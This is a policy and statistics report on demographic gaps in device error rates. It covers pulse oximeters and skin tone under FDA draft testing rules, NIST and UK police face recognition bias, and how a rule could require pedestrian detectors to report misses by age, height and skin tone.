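Melanin, the pigment in skin, also absorbs light. Dividing by the steady signal removes only part of its effect, although it should remove all of it because melanin doesn't pulse. Experiments on live pigs in *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry* showed that pigment made the red signal, and therefore the oximeter's output, respond less to changes in oxygen. If pigment lowered *R* from 1.0 to 0.9, the textbook formula would give 87.5 percent instead of 85. A maker that derived its curve mostly from light-skinned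 volunteers would build this error into every device it sold.

Regulators therefore have stronger evidence to act on for pulse oximeters than for pedestrian detectors, where studies disagree about which skin tones are detected less accurately and nobody has established a cause.

### Low oxygen that oximeters missed

In 2020 researchers at the University of Michigan compared oximeter readings with measurements from arterial blood taken within ten minutes of each reading. Among readings of 92 to 96 percent, they counted how often the true saturation was below 88 percent, a level that would normally worry a doctor.

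| Hospitals | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan, 2020 | 88 of 749 readings (11.7%) | 99 of 2,778 readings (3.6%) |
| Intensive care units at 178 hospitals, 2014–2015 | 160 of 939 readings (17.0%) | 546 of 8,795 readings (6.2%) |

Black patients had hidden low oxygen about three times as often as white patients. The combined Michigan rate was 5.3 percent, much closer to the rate for white patients than to the rate for Black patients, just as a pedestrian detector's overall miss rate stays close to its rate for adults. Adjusting for age, sex and the state of the patients' circulation hardly changed the Michigan figures.

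The researchers used hospital records, which gave patients' race but not their skin tone and covered only patients whose doctors had a reason to take arterial blood. Later research has still mostly supported their findings. NEJM Journal Watch describes a study of more than 128,000 paired measurements from over 26,000 adults at three American medical centres, in which Black patients were again more likely to have low oxygen that the oximeter missed. Healio (2025) cites a review in which 30 of 44 studies found that oximeters were inaccurate on darker skin.

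Patients with hidden low oxygen also later had worse organ function and died in hospital more often than patients who had seemed equally ill at first. A doctor who sees a reassuring oximeter reading may give oxygen too late, but this doesn't prove the oximeter caused the harm, since low oxygen can itself be a sign of worsening illness.

The error can affect diagnosis too. Sleep laboratories often count a partial blockage of breathing only if the patient's oxygen falls by a set amount. Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) reports that this method detected roughly 20 percent fewer breathing events in Black participants than in white ones. A flattened signal like the one measured in the pigs could produce this result, because it would make each fall look smaller.

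An independent British review of equity in medical devices, led by the public health professor Margaret Whitehead, concluded in March 2024 that oximeters can overestimate blood oxygen in people with darker skin. It called for makers of new models to supply enough clinical data to show that the devices are accurate for these patients. Its evidence of actual harm came from American hospitals.

The best British data on accuracy come from *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (Martin, Doidge and colleagues, January 2026), which tested five fingertip models that the National Health Service had lent to Covid patients at home. The researchers took 11,018 paired measurements from 903 patients in 24 English intensive care units and measured each patient's skin tone with an instrument. They deliberately recruited more people with dark skin than a random sample would contain.

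On average, the oximeters read 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher on dark skin than on light skin, but the difference in missed cases was far larger. Under the home scheme, patients were to seek medical help at a reading of 94 percent or less and go to an emergency department at 92 percent or less. When the true saturation was 92 percent or less, the five models read above 94 percent in 7.6 to 62.2 percent of cases for patients with dark skin, compared with 1.2 to 26.9 percent for those with light skin.

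A small average error can have this effect because so many patients are close to the cut-off. Suppose an oximeter's random error has a standard deviation of 2 points. With no bias, it would read above 94 percent for about 16 percent of patients whose true level was 92. If it also read 1.5 points too high on average, that share would rise to 40 percent. The same bias would cut false alarms among patients whose true level was 96 from 16 percent to 4 percent. Martin and colleagues also found fewer false alarms on darker skin. The effect is like raising a pedestrian detector's confidence threshold for one group only.

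Ratios can mislead here too. The worst model missed 62.2 percent of cases on dark skin and 26.9 percent on light skin, but the ratio between those rates, 2.3, was the smallest of the five models. The study's patients were on ventilators, so the exact rates may not apply to people at home, but every model did worse on dark skin.

### From two volunteers to 150

In 2013 the FDA recommended that makers test an oximeter on at least ten people, including at least two with dark skin, according to MedTech Dive. For larger trials, it recommended that 15 percent of participants have dark skin. Two people are too few to show much about a group. If an oximeter's average error varied between people with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the average for two people would have a margin of error of about 2 points either way, more than the gap that Martin and colleagues found for any model.

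Many makers may not have followed even this advice. Sleep Review reports that Johns Hopkins researchers searched the public summaries of cleared devices for 17 terms related to race, ethnicity or skin colour. Only 25 percent of the summaries since 2016 contained any of them, up from 4.1 percent before the guidance. A maker could have tested dark-skinned people without mentioning it in the summary, but a hospital choosing between devices would have had no way of knowing.

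The FDA's new draft, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), recommends testing an oximeter on at least 150 healthy adults. In the laboratory, testers lower each volunteer's oxygen in steps to about 70 percent and compare the oximeter with arterial blood at least 20 times, which gives at least 3,000 pairs of readings in total. An assessor matches the volunteer's forehead to the Monk scale, a chart of ten skin colours, and an instrument measures the same skin's individual typology angle, a number that falls as skin gets darker. At least a quarter of the volunteers should come from each of three groups: Monk tones 1 to 4, 5 to 7 and 8 to 10. Half of the darkest group should also have an angle of −50° or lower, so that a maker can't fill it with people who only just qualify. Men and women should each make up at least 40 percent of every group.

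An oximeter then has to meet three criteria. The first is overall accuracy, which the FDA measures as:

error = √(average of (reading − true saturation)²)

The overall error must be below 3 points. This limit alone would not protect dark-skinned patients. If the random error were 2 points for everyone, and readings for the quarter of volunteers with the darkest skin were also 3 points too high, the overall error would be √(4 + 0.25 × 9), or 2.5 points, and the device would pass.

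The other two criteria limit how much the average error can differ between skin tones. The difference between any two Monk groups must be less than 1.5 percentage points when true saturation is above 85 percent, and less than 3.5 points when it is between 70 and 85 percent. The same limits apply between skin tones 100° apart in typology angle, measured where the sensor touches the skin.

The maker must show with statistical confidence that the gap is below the limit. A device with a measured gap of 1.0 point passes if the margin of error is 0.4 but fails if it is 0.6. This reverses the usual incentive by giving makers a reason to test more people. A device tested on a sample as small as the group of children in Li and colleagues' rain tests would almost certainly fail, so a maker could not use a small sample to hide a gap.

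The limits apply to the average error and not to missed cases. Martin and colleagues found average gaps as small as 0.6 points, yet every model missed low oxygen at least 2.3 times as often on dark skin. A device could therefore stay within the 1.5-point limit and still miss low oxygen much more often on dark skin, which is the error that matters to patients.

Pulse oximeters that meet the criteria could carry a prominent statement that they perform comparably across skin tones, and the FDA plans to list them on its website. For prescription models, the FDA also recommends publishing the average error, with its margin of error, for each of the three Monk skin tone groups. All models would carry a warning that skin pigment can affect readings.

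Pulse oximeters are harder to test for children than for adults, which is the opposite of the situation with cars, where a laboratory can use a child mannequin. The FDA's study design calls for healthy adults who can tolerate having their oxygen lowered. For oximeters meant for children under 12, the draft recommends testing the child's sensor on adults of varied skin tones, then checking it against arterial blood samples from young patients. Testing on an adult's finger can't show how well a sensor fits a newborn's foot, and the hospital samples may not cover the whole range of oxygen levels.

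### Cost, recruitment and devices already in use

The draft was still not final in December 2026, and even final FDA guidance is only a recommendation. *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, the FDA's list of planned documents, listed the draft as "under construction" with a new title, *Pulse Oximeters – Assessing Clinical and Scientific Evidence*. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported that finishing it is a second-tier priority for the year to September 2027, which means the FDA will publish it if it has the resources. Until the draft is final, the 2013 guidance remains in effect.

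Lipnick, Ehie, Igaga and colleagues called the draft a great step forward but warned that it could have unintended negative consequences unless the FDA refined it, according to Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines*. One obvious risk is that a trial with 15 times as many people is expensive, especially for a maker of cheap devices, and higher prices could leave some clinics without an oximeter. The draft reduces the expense somewhat by letting makers test similar sensors as a group, skip new trials for changes that don't affect the light path or the calculation, and in some cases use hospital data for devices already on sale.

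Recruitment may be the harder problem. A trial of 150 people needs at least 38 in the darkest group, 19 of them with an angle of −50° or lower. Among the 150 patients whom Martin and colleagues classed as dark, the median angle was −44°, so at most 75 of the study's 903 patients would have met that limit, even though the study had sought out people with dark skin. The comparison is inexact because the British team measured the back of the hand and the FDA asks for the forehead.

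Large makers are already acting ahead of the final version. Companies in Minnesota told the Star Tribune they were working on more diverse trials before the draft appeared. In 2026 the FDA cleared a new processor that Medtronic says it designed for more consistent readings across skin tones. Pennic (2026) reported in *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor* that the FDA also cleared a Philips sensor with an error of 1.6 points across diverse skin tones. That is well under the 3-point limit, but a single overall figure can't rule out a gap between skin tones. If the random error was 1.4 points for everyone, an overall error of 1.6 points could still mean that readings for a quarter of the volunteers were 1.5 points too high on average.

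Older devices will stay in use for years. The FDA recommends that their makers collect and submit data on skin tone, and promises to review it within about 30 days if the device hasn't changed. It expects some current models to meet the new criteria already. But the draft doesn't require makers to test old models or hospitals to replace them. Fox reports in *FDA updates guidance on pulse ox devices used in healthcare* that Medtronic agreed to warn its hospital customers in California about readings on darker skin. The draft also leaves out oximeters sold for sport, aviation or general wellness, which the FDA does not review before sale.

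### Three ways to measure skin tone

Wilson and colleagues labelled pedestrians using the Fitzpatrick scale, which the dermatologist Thomas Fitzpatrick devised in 1975 to choose safe doses of ultraviolet light for treating skin disease. Its six types run from people who always burn to people who almost never do. The first version had four types, all for white skin, and the two for brown and black skin came later, so the scale makes few distinctions among darker tones. It measures how skin reacts to the sun, based on what people remember about sunburn, so someone labelling a photograph has to guess the type from colour.

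The sociologist Ellis Monk developed the Monk Skin Tone scale, which Google released in 2022. An assessor picks the colour closest to the person's skin. The FDA describes agreement between assessors as high, citing research on people who labelled photographs. But assessors can agree and all be wrong, for instance if they all work in the same poor lighting. The FDA recommends printing charts professionally and checking their colours with an instrument, because a badly printed chart would shift every result.

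The individual typology angle comes from a spectrophotometer or similar instrument held against the skin. The instrument reports lightness, *L*\*, from 0 for black to 100 for white, and a second value, *b*\*, that rises as the colour becomes yellower:

angle = arctan((*L*\* − 50) / *b*\*)

Skin with an *L*\* of 65 and a *b*\* of 15 has an angle of 45°, which counts as light. With the same *b*\* and an *L*\* of 35, the angle is −45°, which counts as dark. Martin and colleagues took four readings per patient, and the typical standard error was 3°, which is small compared with the 90° difference between their typical light-skinned and dark-skinned patients. They argue that using an instrument avoids major limitations of the Fitzpatrick scale and colour charts, though the angle ignores redness.

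The FDA publishes the exact colour of each Monk tone, so it is possible to calculate the angles and compare the two measures.

| Monk tone | FDA group | Angle of the printed colour | Category used by Martin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lightest | 83° | Very light |
| 2 | Lightest | 80° | Very light |
| 3 | Lightest | 72° | Very light |
| 4 | Lightest | 65° | Very light |
| 5 | Middle | 50° | Light |
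| 6 | Middle | 11° | Tan |
| 7 | Middle | −20° | Brown |
| 8 | Darkest | −55° | Dark |
| 9 | Darkest | −78° | Dark |
| 10 | Darkest | −84° | Dark |

The measures don't correspond closely. Four of the ten tones are "very light", a category that included only 13 of the 903 British patients. Only the sixth tone falls between 50° and −20°, a range that covers most of the "intermediate", "tan" and "brown" categories, which together included 71 percent of the patients. The gap between tones 7 and 8 matters most, because it separates the FDA's middle and darkest groups. A volunteer at −40° is about equally far from both tones, so two careful assessors could choose different groups. Using an instrument as well as the chart helps prevent this.

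### Skin in a clinic and skin on a street at night

A spectrophotometer supplies its own light and blocks all other light. The operator can choose an even patch of skin and repeat the measurement. A car's camera has to use whatever light a street lamp or headlight casts on a face, and its software then adjusts the brightness and colour of the image.

If the face of the light-skinned person above, whose angle is 45°, appears in the image at a quarter of its proper brightness, its *L*\* falls from 65 to 35 and its *b*\* from 15 to about 9.5, which gives an angle of −58°. By this calculation the person would count as dark-skinned and would even meet the FDA's −50° limit. A fourfold drop in brightness is modest on a street. The light levels for daylight and darkness in the US braking tests differ by a factor of at least 10,000. A camera compensates for the overall light level, but it can't do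 so separately for one face in shadow beside bright headlights.

Annotators can allow for the lighting by looking at the rest of the scene, but Wilson and colleagues found that even a single annotator was often inconsistent. The Monk scale would give annotators better categories than the Fitzpatrick scale, but it would not make the images any better lit.

A vehicle maker could instead measure volunteers' skin tone indoors, as clinical oximeter studies do, then have them walk past its cars at night at a safe distance. The skin-tone labels would be reliable even when people appeared dark or distant in the images. But the FDA's sample size would be too small for this test. An oximeter gives a numerical reading, and 20 readings per person can reveal a small average error. A detector either finds a person or doesn't, and by Wilson and colleagues' formula, the margin of error for 38 people seen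 once each would be 28 percentage points. Filming each person many times would help, but repeated images of the same 38 people can't show how well the detector would work on others.

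## Face recognition and published error rates by group

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government measurement laboratory, has reported since 2017 how the error rates of face recognition software vary between groups. It names the developers but sets no pass mark, so its work is a test of what publication can achieve without one. British police have used similar tests to choose software and settings.

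Face recognition software turns each face into a list of numbers and scores how similar two faces are. A score at or above the match threshold counts as a match. The software can make a false match between two different people, or miss a match between two photographs of the same person. Some systems compare one face with one photograph, as when a traveller shows a passport. Others search a database for a face, as the police do.

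### NIST's 2019 study

*Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) tested 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The images were mugshots and photographs from visa applications, applications for immigration benefits, and border crossings. Government records supplied each person's age and sex, along with race for the mugshots and country of birth for the other images.

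False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while rates of missed matches usually differed by a factor of less than 3. In the application photographs, false matches were most common among people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common among Eastern Europeans. Women had more false matches than men, and children and old people had more than middle-aged adults. Several algorithms developed in China had low false match rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that the choice of training photographs matters. But the study did not investigate causes or relate errors to skin tone.

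The most accurate algorithms made far fewer errors, which limited how large the gaps between groups could be. Some developers, including Idemia and NEC, supplied database search software with no detectable gap in false matches. *The Critics Were Wrong* (2020), from the technology think tank ITIF, used these results to argue that the best algorithms were neither racist nor sexist.

The industry also argues that large ratios can come from tiny error rates. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* gives an example in which the false match rate was 0.1 percent for Black women, ten times the rate for white men. Such rates may matter little when a phone checks its owner's face. But if software with those rates compared a person's face with each of 1,000 photographs of other people from the same group, it would produce at least one false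 match for 63 percent of Black women and 10 percent of white men. A police search of that kind would need a much stricter match threshold than a phone does.

### How the public tables work

Companies and a few universities submit software to NIST, which tests it on photographs NIST holds. Developers agree to let NIST publish the results, and a good result helps sell the software. According to the Office of the Policing Chief Scientific Adviser's *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (2023), two British police forces knew from NIST's tests that their algorithm performed well.

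NIST's *FRTE Demographics* has a table of false match rates for each algorithm. NIST sets each algorithm's match threshold so that its overall false match rate is 3 in 100,000, and uses that threshold for everyone. It compares photographs of different people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. For each algorithm, the table gives the lowest and highest rates among 50 groups (five regions, five age groups and two sexes) and several measures of the spread between them. A second table covers missed matches by region of birth, using medium-quality airport photographs.

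Many academic studies adjusted the match threshold for each group until every group had the same false match rate, then compared missed matches. Grother and colleagues pointed out that this hides the gap in false matches that people would experience, because nearly all real systems use one threshold for everyone.

NIST last updated the tables on 5 March 2025, so they don't cover newer software. They rank algorithms by how much their error rates differ between groups, and NIST warns that false match rates can vary by group even when the photographs are excellent. It attributes some missed matches to poor photography, such as too little light on dark skin or a camera not adjusted for a very short person. Those causes are much closer to the problems a pedestrian detector faces.

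### An international standard for measuring gaps

ISO/IEC 19795-10, *Quantifying biometric system performance variation across demographic groups* (2024), sets out how to test for such gaps. Before the test, the tester must write down which groups and errors it will compare, how it will determine each person's group, the smallest gap the test should detect and how many people that requires. The tester must also report any differences between the test conditions and those in which the system will operate. Other clauses cover reporting the test population, the gaps, the trade-off between the two kinds of error and the policy for setting thresholds.

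The standard allows testers to express a gap between two groups as a difference or a ratio. For more than two groups, they can divide the highest error rate by the geometric mean of all the rates, or calculate a Gini coefficient, which is zero when every group has the same rate and rises as errors become concentrated in a few groups. The standard leaves regulators and buyers to decide how large a gap is acceptable.

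The ISO/IEC standard also advises testers not to infer a person's group from the photograph under test, because a fault in the picture could then affect both the label and the result. Wilson and colleagues and Li and colleagues both had to label pedestrians from the images under test. The standard covers only systems that recognise individuals, so a car maker could use its methods but could not claim that it applies to a pedestrian detector. ISO/IEC marked it for revision in January 2025, less than four months after publishing it.

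### Error rates on the British police database

British police search about 19 million custody photographs on the Police National Database, typically for a face from CCTV or a phone. They make around 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The software, made by Cognitec, returns a list of possible matches, which a trained operator and an investigating officer check. Police treat a match as intelligence, not evidence.

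The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, tested this software for the Home Office, the interior ministry. It photographed 401 volunteers, recruited from the police cadets and from agencies for actors and extras, and searched for them among about 180,000 real custody photographs. The volunteers stated their own ethnicity. The table gives results from the NPL's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). The second column gives the share of searches that found a person who was in the database. The other columns give the share that returned a false match when the person was not in the database.

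| Match threshold | Found, everyone | Asian women | Asian men | Black women | Black men | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0% | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 20.9% | 15.8% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 48.0% | 38.6% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 14.9% | 8.4% |

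At the strictest setting, the system made no false matches, but it found a smaller share of Black people (87 percent) than of white people (91 percent) or Asian people (98 percent).

As with pedestrian detectors, the ratio between two groups' error rates can fall while the difference grows. At a match threshold of 0.80, the false match rate was 5.5 percent for Black people and 0.04 percent for white people. At 0.70, the rates were 51.0 and 11.6 percent. The difference grew from about 5 percentage points to 39, while the ratio fell from about 140 to 4.4. The ratio is also undefined when the group with the lowest error rate has no errors, as at 0.85.

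Press reports said that the software produced false matches for Black women almost 100 times as often as for white women. That figure appears to depend on a single white woman, because the margin of error for white people at a threshold of 0.80 is as large as the rate itself. But the gap is real, since the ratio is still 12 at a threshold of 0.75, where there are more errors to count.

NPL pointed out that false matches do more harm to people already in the database, who may come under suspicion, than to the unknown person in the search photograph. The number of people falsely matched in each group also depends on whom the police search for. With equal numbers of searches for each group at a threshold of 0.70, Black women made up 37 percent of the top false matches and white men 4 percent. When NPL adjusted the searches to match arrest figures, Black women made up 9 percent and white men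 29 percent.

### The stricter setting that police abandoned

Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, reported that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher match threshold, which significantly reduced the bias, according to its own documents. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the decision the next month. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56 to 14 percent, or from 14,000 to 3,500 searches a month out of 25,000.

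Those figures don't show how many useful leads police lost, because some of the missing matches must have been false. In NPL's test, even the strictest setting lost only about 8 percent of correct matches. But the volunteers' photographs were much better than typical CCTV images, and a poor image lowers the score of a correct match too. To judge the decision, the council needed to know how many of the missing matches officers would have confirmed.

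The Home Office and the council refused to disclose the current setting, but the Home Office says this setting finds more than 99 percent of people who are in the database. Based on NPL's table, that suggests a threshold of about 0.80 or lower. At those thresholds, roughly one in ten or more searches for Black women return a false match. Police had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, though nobody knows how many people they questioned because of a false match.

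The Home Office has bought replacement software from Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) found a range of settings at which the software made no errors with the same volunteers, but significant gaps outside that range. On 4 November 2026, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) called this software "without bias" and said forces could start using it in 2027. A test with 60 Black women is too small to support that claim. Even if the software were prone to false matches for 5 percent of Black women, about one in 20 samples of that size would include none of them.

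The government also promised a law requiring independent tests for bias by age, gender and race, and a watchdog that could ask a court to stop a force from using the technology. The government did not announce a maximum gap in error rates between groups. In *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner welcomed the plan but asked how national technical standards would emerge and whether the watchdog would have enough resources.

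A limit on the gap in error rates between groups would need a better test of fairness than the one the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) used for Cognitec and Idemia software. In those tests, software could count as equitable if the differences between groups were not statistically significant, so a small sample made it easier to pass. The FDA's draft guidance on pulse oximeters avoids this problem by making the manufacturer prove that the gap is small. NPL used a more useful criterion in its *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), which tested software that compares passers-by with a watchlist. Police guidance suggests that fewer than 1 in 1,000 people should trigger a false alert, and NPL applied that limit to the group with the highest rate. The software failed at one setting partly because that group's rate exceeded the limit.

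### Whether publication narrowed the gaps

Face recognition has become more accurate since NIST started publishing results by group. Slides by Grother show "broad durable gains" for one American developer between 2017 and 2026. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* says that Cognitec has updated its software several times since releasing the police version in 2020, and that NIST's tests showed improvement.

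This doesn't prove that publication caused gaps to narrow. Developers also gained better training methods and had commercial reasons to reduce errors for everyone, which also tends to shrink gaps. Some search software already had no detectable gap in 2019, before NIST had published any results by group for that kind of software. There is no comparison group of similar developers whose results stayed private. Weak developers may also stop submitting, which would improve the tables without improving any product.

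NIST had been giving developers their results by group since 2017 to encourage them to fix the gaps, but in 2019 it said only that such fixes "may have happened in some cases". Developers' main incentive was to reduce missed matches overall, so NIST planned to report results in a way that would push them towards equal false match rates. Its current tables rank developers on how equal those rates are across groups.

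The British case gives clearer evidence about the effect on buyers. NPL's findings led police chiefs to tighten the setting while the results were still private, but the chiefs later loosened it again, also before publication. Publication in December 2025 brought in outsiders who could object. The Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police. The Home Office had already bought the new software before it published the results, so publication can't explain that purchase. Police were still using the 2020 software in late 2026, so the better product had not yet helped.

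### Fair error rates and unwanted uses

Publishing error rates can also make a harmful use look acceptable. Big Brother Watch's *BBW Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026) objects that face recognition is intrusive and has spread through police forces without specific legislation. The biometrics commissioner says that live face recognition conflicts with rights to privacy and peaceful assembly. Equal error rates would not answer either objection, since software that identified every protester correctly would threaten anonymous protest more than software that often failed. A government could still cite a good result as a reason to expand surveillance.

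The objection is weaker for pedestrian detection because people benefit when a car detects them. But a company could still use equal miss rates to defend a service that is unsafe for other reasons, such as one whose cars drive too fast past schools.

### What vehicle regulators could copy

Three features of NIST's tests would also suit tests of pedestrian detectors. A neutral tester has no product to sell and can apply the same rules to every company. A hidden test set stops developers from training on the test images. Publishing results by name lets buyers and regulators compare products and puts pressure on individual companies, which an anonymous average would not do.

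NIST's tests would be harder to copy for pedestrian detectors. NIST can give every face recognition algorithm the same photographs, but a pedestrian detector depends on its vehicle's cameras, radar or lidar. A detector tuned to one maker's camera might do badly on images from another's, which it would never use on the road. Testing the detector alone would also leave out how the vehicle tracks pedestrians and brakes for them.

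Face recognition and pedestrian detection also differ in which error does more harm. In a police search, a false match can put an innocent person under suspicion, while in driving, the error that injures a pedestrian is usually a miss. The hundredfold gaps that NIST found were in false matches, so they are weak evidence of how unequal a detector's misses are likely to be. In both cases, however, the operator may prefer the more harmful setting. A low match threshold gives police more leads but also more false matches, and a high confidence threshold gives passengers a smoother ride but causes more misses. Published error rates would therefore be of little use unless the car used the same threshold on the road as in the test.

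## What a rule on reporting by group would have to specify

If a rule only required manufacturers to report pedestrian detection by group, they could still choose the confidence threshold, test, groups and sample, and each choice could make a gap look smaller. A useful rule would therefore specify what manufacturers measure, which groups they report on, what data they use and who sees the results.

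### What a single average hides

Faster R-CNN, one of the more accurate detectors that Li and colleagues tested, missed 5.24 percent of 19,524 adults and 26.06 percent of 591 children. That is about 1,023 adults and 154 children, for a pooled miss rate of 5.9 percent. Even if the detector had missed every child, the pooled rate would have been only 8.0 percent.

An average also gives manufacturers little reason to work on detecting children in particular. Halving the miss rate for children would prevent 77 misses in this sample, but cutting the rate for adults from 5.24 to 4.85 percent would improve the average by about as much.

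The pooled rate also depends on who is in the test set. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of software that correctly recognises 95 percent of cats and 85 percent of dogs. A tester with 900 cats and 100 dogs would measure 94 percent accuracy, and one with the opposite mix would measure 86 percent. By the same arithmetic, Faster R-CNN would have a miss rate of 15.7 percent in a test set with equal numbers of adults and children.

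Wiesbrock proposes matching the test set to the situations the system will encounter in use. This gives a sound overall figure but is an inefficient way to measure a small group. Children were 3 percent of the people Li and colleagues labelled, so a test set with that mix would need about 75,000 people to include 2,200 children. A rule could instead require a test set with a larger share of children, a separate figure for them, and an overall figure weighted to match the mix on the street.

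### Detection, braking or injuries

| Measure | What it captures | What it leaves out | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate in single images | Weaknesses in the detector | Tracking, speed and braking | Labelling thousands of people |
| Distance or time at first detection | How much room the car has to react | Whether the car reacts well | Establishing where each person was |
| Braking on a track | The whole car's response | Most situations and appearances | Running each test separately |
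| Injuries and collisions on the road | Actual harm | The cause of the harm | Waiting years for enough cases |

The miss rate is the easiest to measure because testers can run a detector on recorded images as often as they like. But it gives the same weight to a person missed at 60 metres as to one missed at 15 metres.

The distance at which the car starts detecting a person continuously is more closely related to whether it can stop than the miss rate is. Suppose this distance is 60 metres for adults and 35 for children. If testers counted misses only among people 20 metres away, both groups would have a miss rate of zero. With the reaction time and braking assumed in earlier examples, the car needs 28 metres to stop from 60 km/h, so it could stop for either. From 70 km/h it needs 37 metres, so it would stop for the adult but hit the child at about 18 km/h.

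For a child who steps out from behind a parked car, testers would instead measure how long the car takes to detect the child once the child comes into view. For both distance and time, manufacturers should report more than the average, which can hide a few very late detections. They could also report the distance by which the car had detected 95 percent of the group.

A braking test covers the whole car, but it produces few results. NHTSA usually ran its 2023 tests five times for each combination of conditions. If a car avoids the mannequin in all five runs, its true contact rate could still be as high as 45 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Track tests are therefore better for catching serious failures and checking manufacturers' other figures than for measuring small gaps between groups. They can also cover situations that are rare in driving data. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at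 Midyear* (2026) reports that in May NHTSA asked for comments on adding rear automatic braking for pedestrians to its consumer ratings. A test of this braking could place a toddler-sized mannequin behind a reversing car.

A regulator ultimately wants to prevent injuries, but data on them accumulate slowly, as Waymo's seven pedestrian injuries in 271 million miles show. The *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in February, would improve the data somewhat by requiring manufacturers to report every crash in which a vehicle using its automated driving system hit a vulnerable road user. For the first five years, they would also have to report the miles driven each quarter. The crash reports would cover injuries and whether a vulnerable road user was involved. The bill does not list the person's age, height or skin tone, though adding a field for age would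 take very little work.

Distance at first detection is probably the best main figure to report, with track tests as a check. Whichever measure a rule uses, it should also require reporting the number of false activations at the same confidence threshold.

### Age, height, skin tone and wheelchairs

Li and colleagues' two annotators had a Cohen's kappa between 0.83 and 0.93 for age, where 1 is perfect agreement. But a single category for children groups toddlers with twelve-year-olds.

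Height is easier to check. A car that measures its distance from a person can calculate the person's height from the image. If the camera's focal length is 1,000 pixels, someone who appears 40 pixels tall at a distance of 30 metres is 1.20 metres tall. Testers can also build a mannequin to an exact height. British law already requires children in cars to use a child seat until they are 12 years old or 135 cm tall, whichever comes first. A rule for pedestrian detection could use bands of under 1 metre, 1 to 1.35 metres, and over 1.35 metres. Short adults would benefit too. However, height does not indicate how children move, so crash reports would still need to include age.

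The rule would need a separate category for wheelchair users, because a wheelchair user could fall into the same height band as a seven-year-old but have a very different outline. Li and colleagues left out disability because it is hard to identify consistently from a car's camera, but a wheelchair is usually visible and easy to include in a staged test. The disability rights organisation DREDF wants every vehicle safety rulemaking to consider the needs of travellers with all types of disability, but a rule on detection could cover only some types because many disabilities are invisible to a camera.

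For skin tone, a rule could use three groups, as the FDA's draft guidance for pulse oximeters does. It would also need to control for clothing. If dark-skinned volunteers wore darker coats, detection errors caused by the coats could be mistaken for errors caused by skin tone. Testers could give everyone the same clothes, then repeat the test with a different set.

Combinations of groups matter because a detector may do worst when two things make a pedestrian hard to detect, such as being a child and being out at night. At night, Faster R-CNN missed 33.80 percent of children and 7.34 percent of adults. The night photographs are enough to establish a gap, but they included only 71 children, so the true miss rate for children could plausibly be anywhere from 23 to 45 percent.

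Adding more combinations makes the problem worse. Two age groups, three skin tones, wheelchair use and day or night make 24 combinations. If a detector detected everyone equally well and testers compared each combination with the average, at least one result would still look significant about 70 percent of the time. A rule should therefore name a few combinations in advance. Children after dark and dark-skinned people after dark are the obvious choices.

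### How many people a test needs

To distinguish a miss rate of *p*₁ in one group from *p*₂ in another, a test needs roughly this many people in each group:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 allows at most a 5 percent chance of declaring a gap that does not exist, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of finding a real gap. For miss rates of 5 and 7 percent, the result is 7.84 × 0.1126 / 0.0004, or about 2,200 people in each group.

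| What the test has to establish | People needed |
|---|---|
| A gap like Faster R-CNN's, 5.24% and 26.06% | 44 in each group |
| A gap between 5% and 7% | 2,200 in each group |
| A gap between 1% and 2% | 2,300 in each group |
| A gap between 0.1% and 0.2% | 23,500 in each group |
| A miss rate below 1%, with no misses | 299 |
| A miss rate below 1%, with one miss | 473 |
| A miss rate below 0.1%, with no misses | 2,995 |

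A few dozen people are enough to reveal a gap as large as Faster R-CNN's. As detectors improve, the gaps shrink and the samples have to grow, even if one group's miss rate is still twice the other's. (Wilson and colleagues calculated that a 5-point gap would require thousands of people, but they used a more cautious formula that does not take advantage of how little a low miss rate varies.)

The last three rows apply to one group at a time and assume 95 percent confidence. If the true miss rate were 1 percent, the chance of 299 detections in a row would be 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5 percent. The test is hard to pass even with a true miss rate below 1 percent. A detector with a rate of 0.5 percent would detect all 299 people only 22 percent of the time.

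All these numbers assume different people. Filming 30 children ten times each gives 300 results, but a detector that misses a child once is likely to miss the same child again. If *m* is the number of recordings of each child and *r* is the correlation between them, the results are worth about this many independent ones:

effective number = total / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

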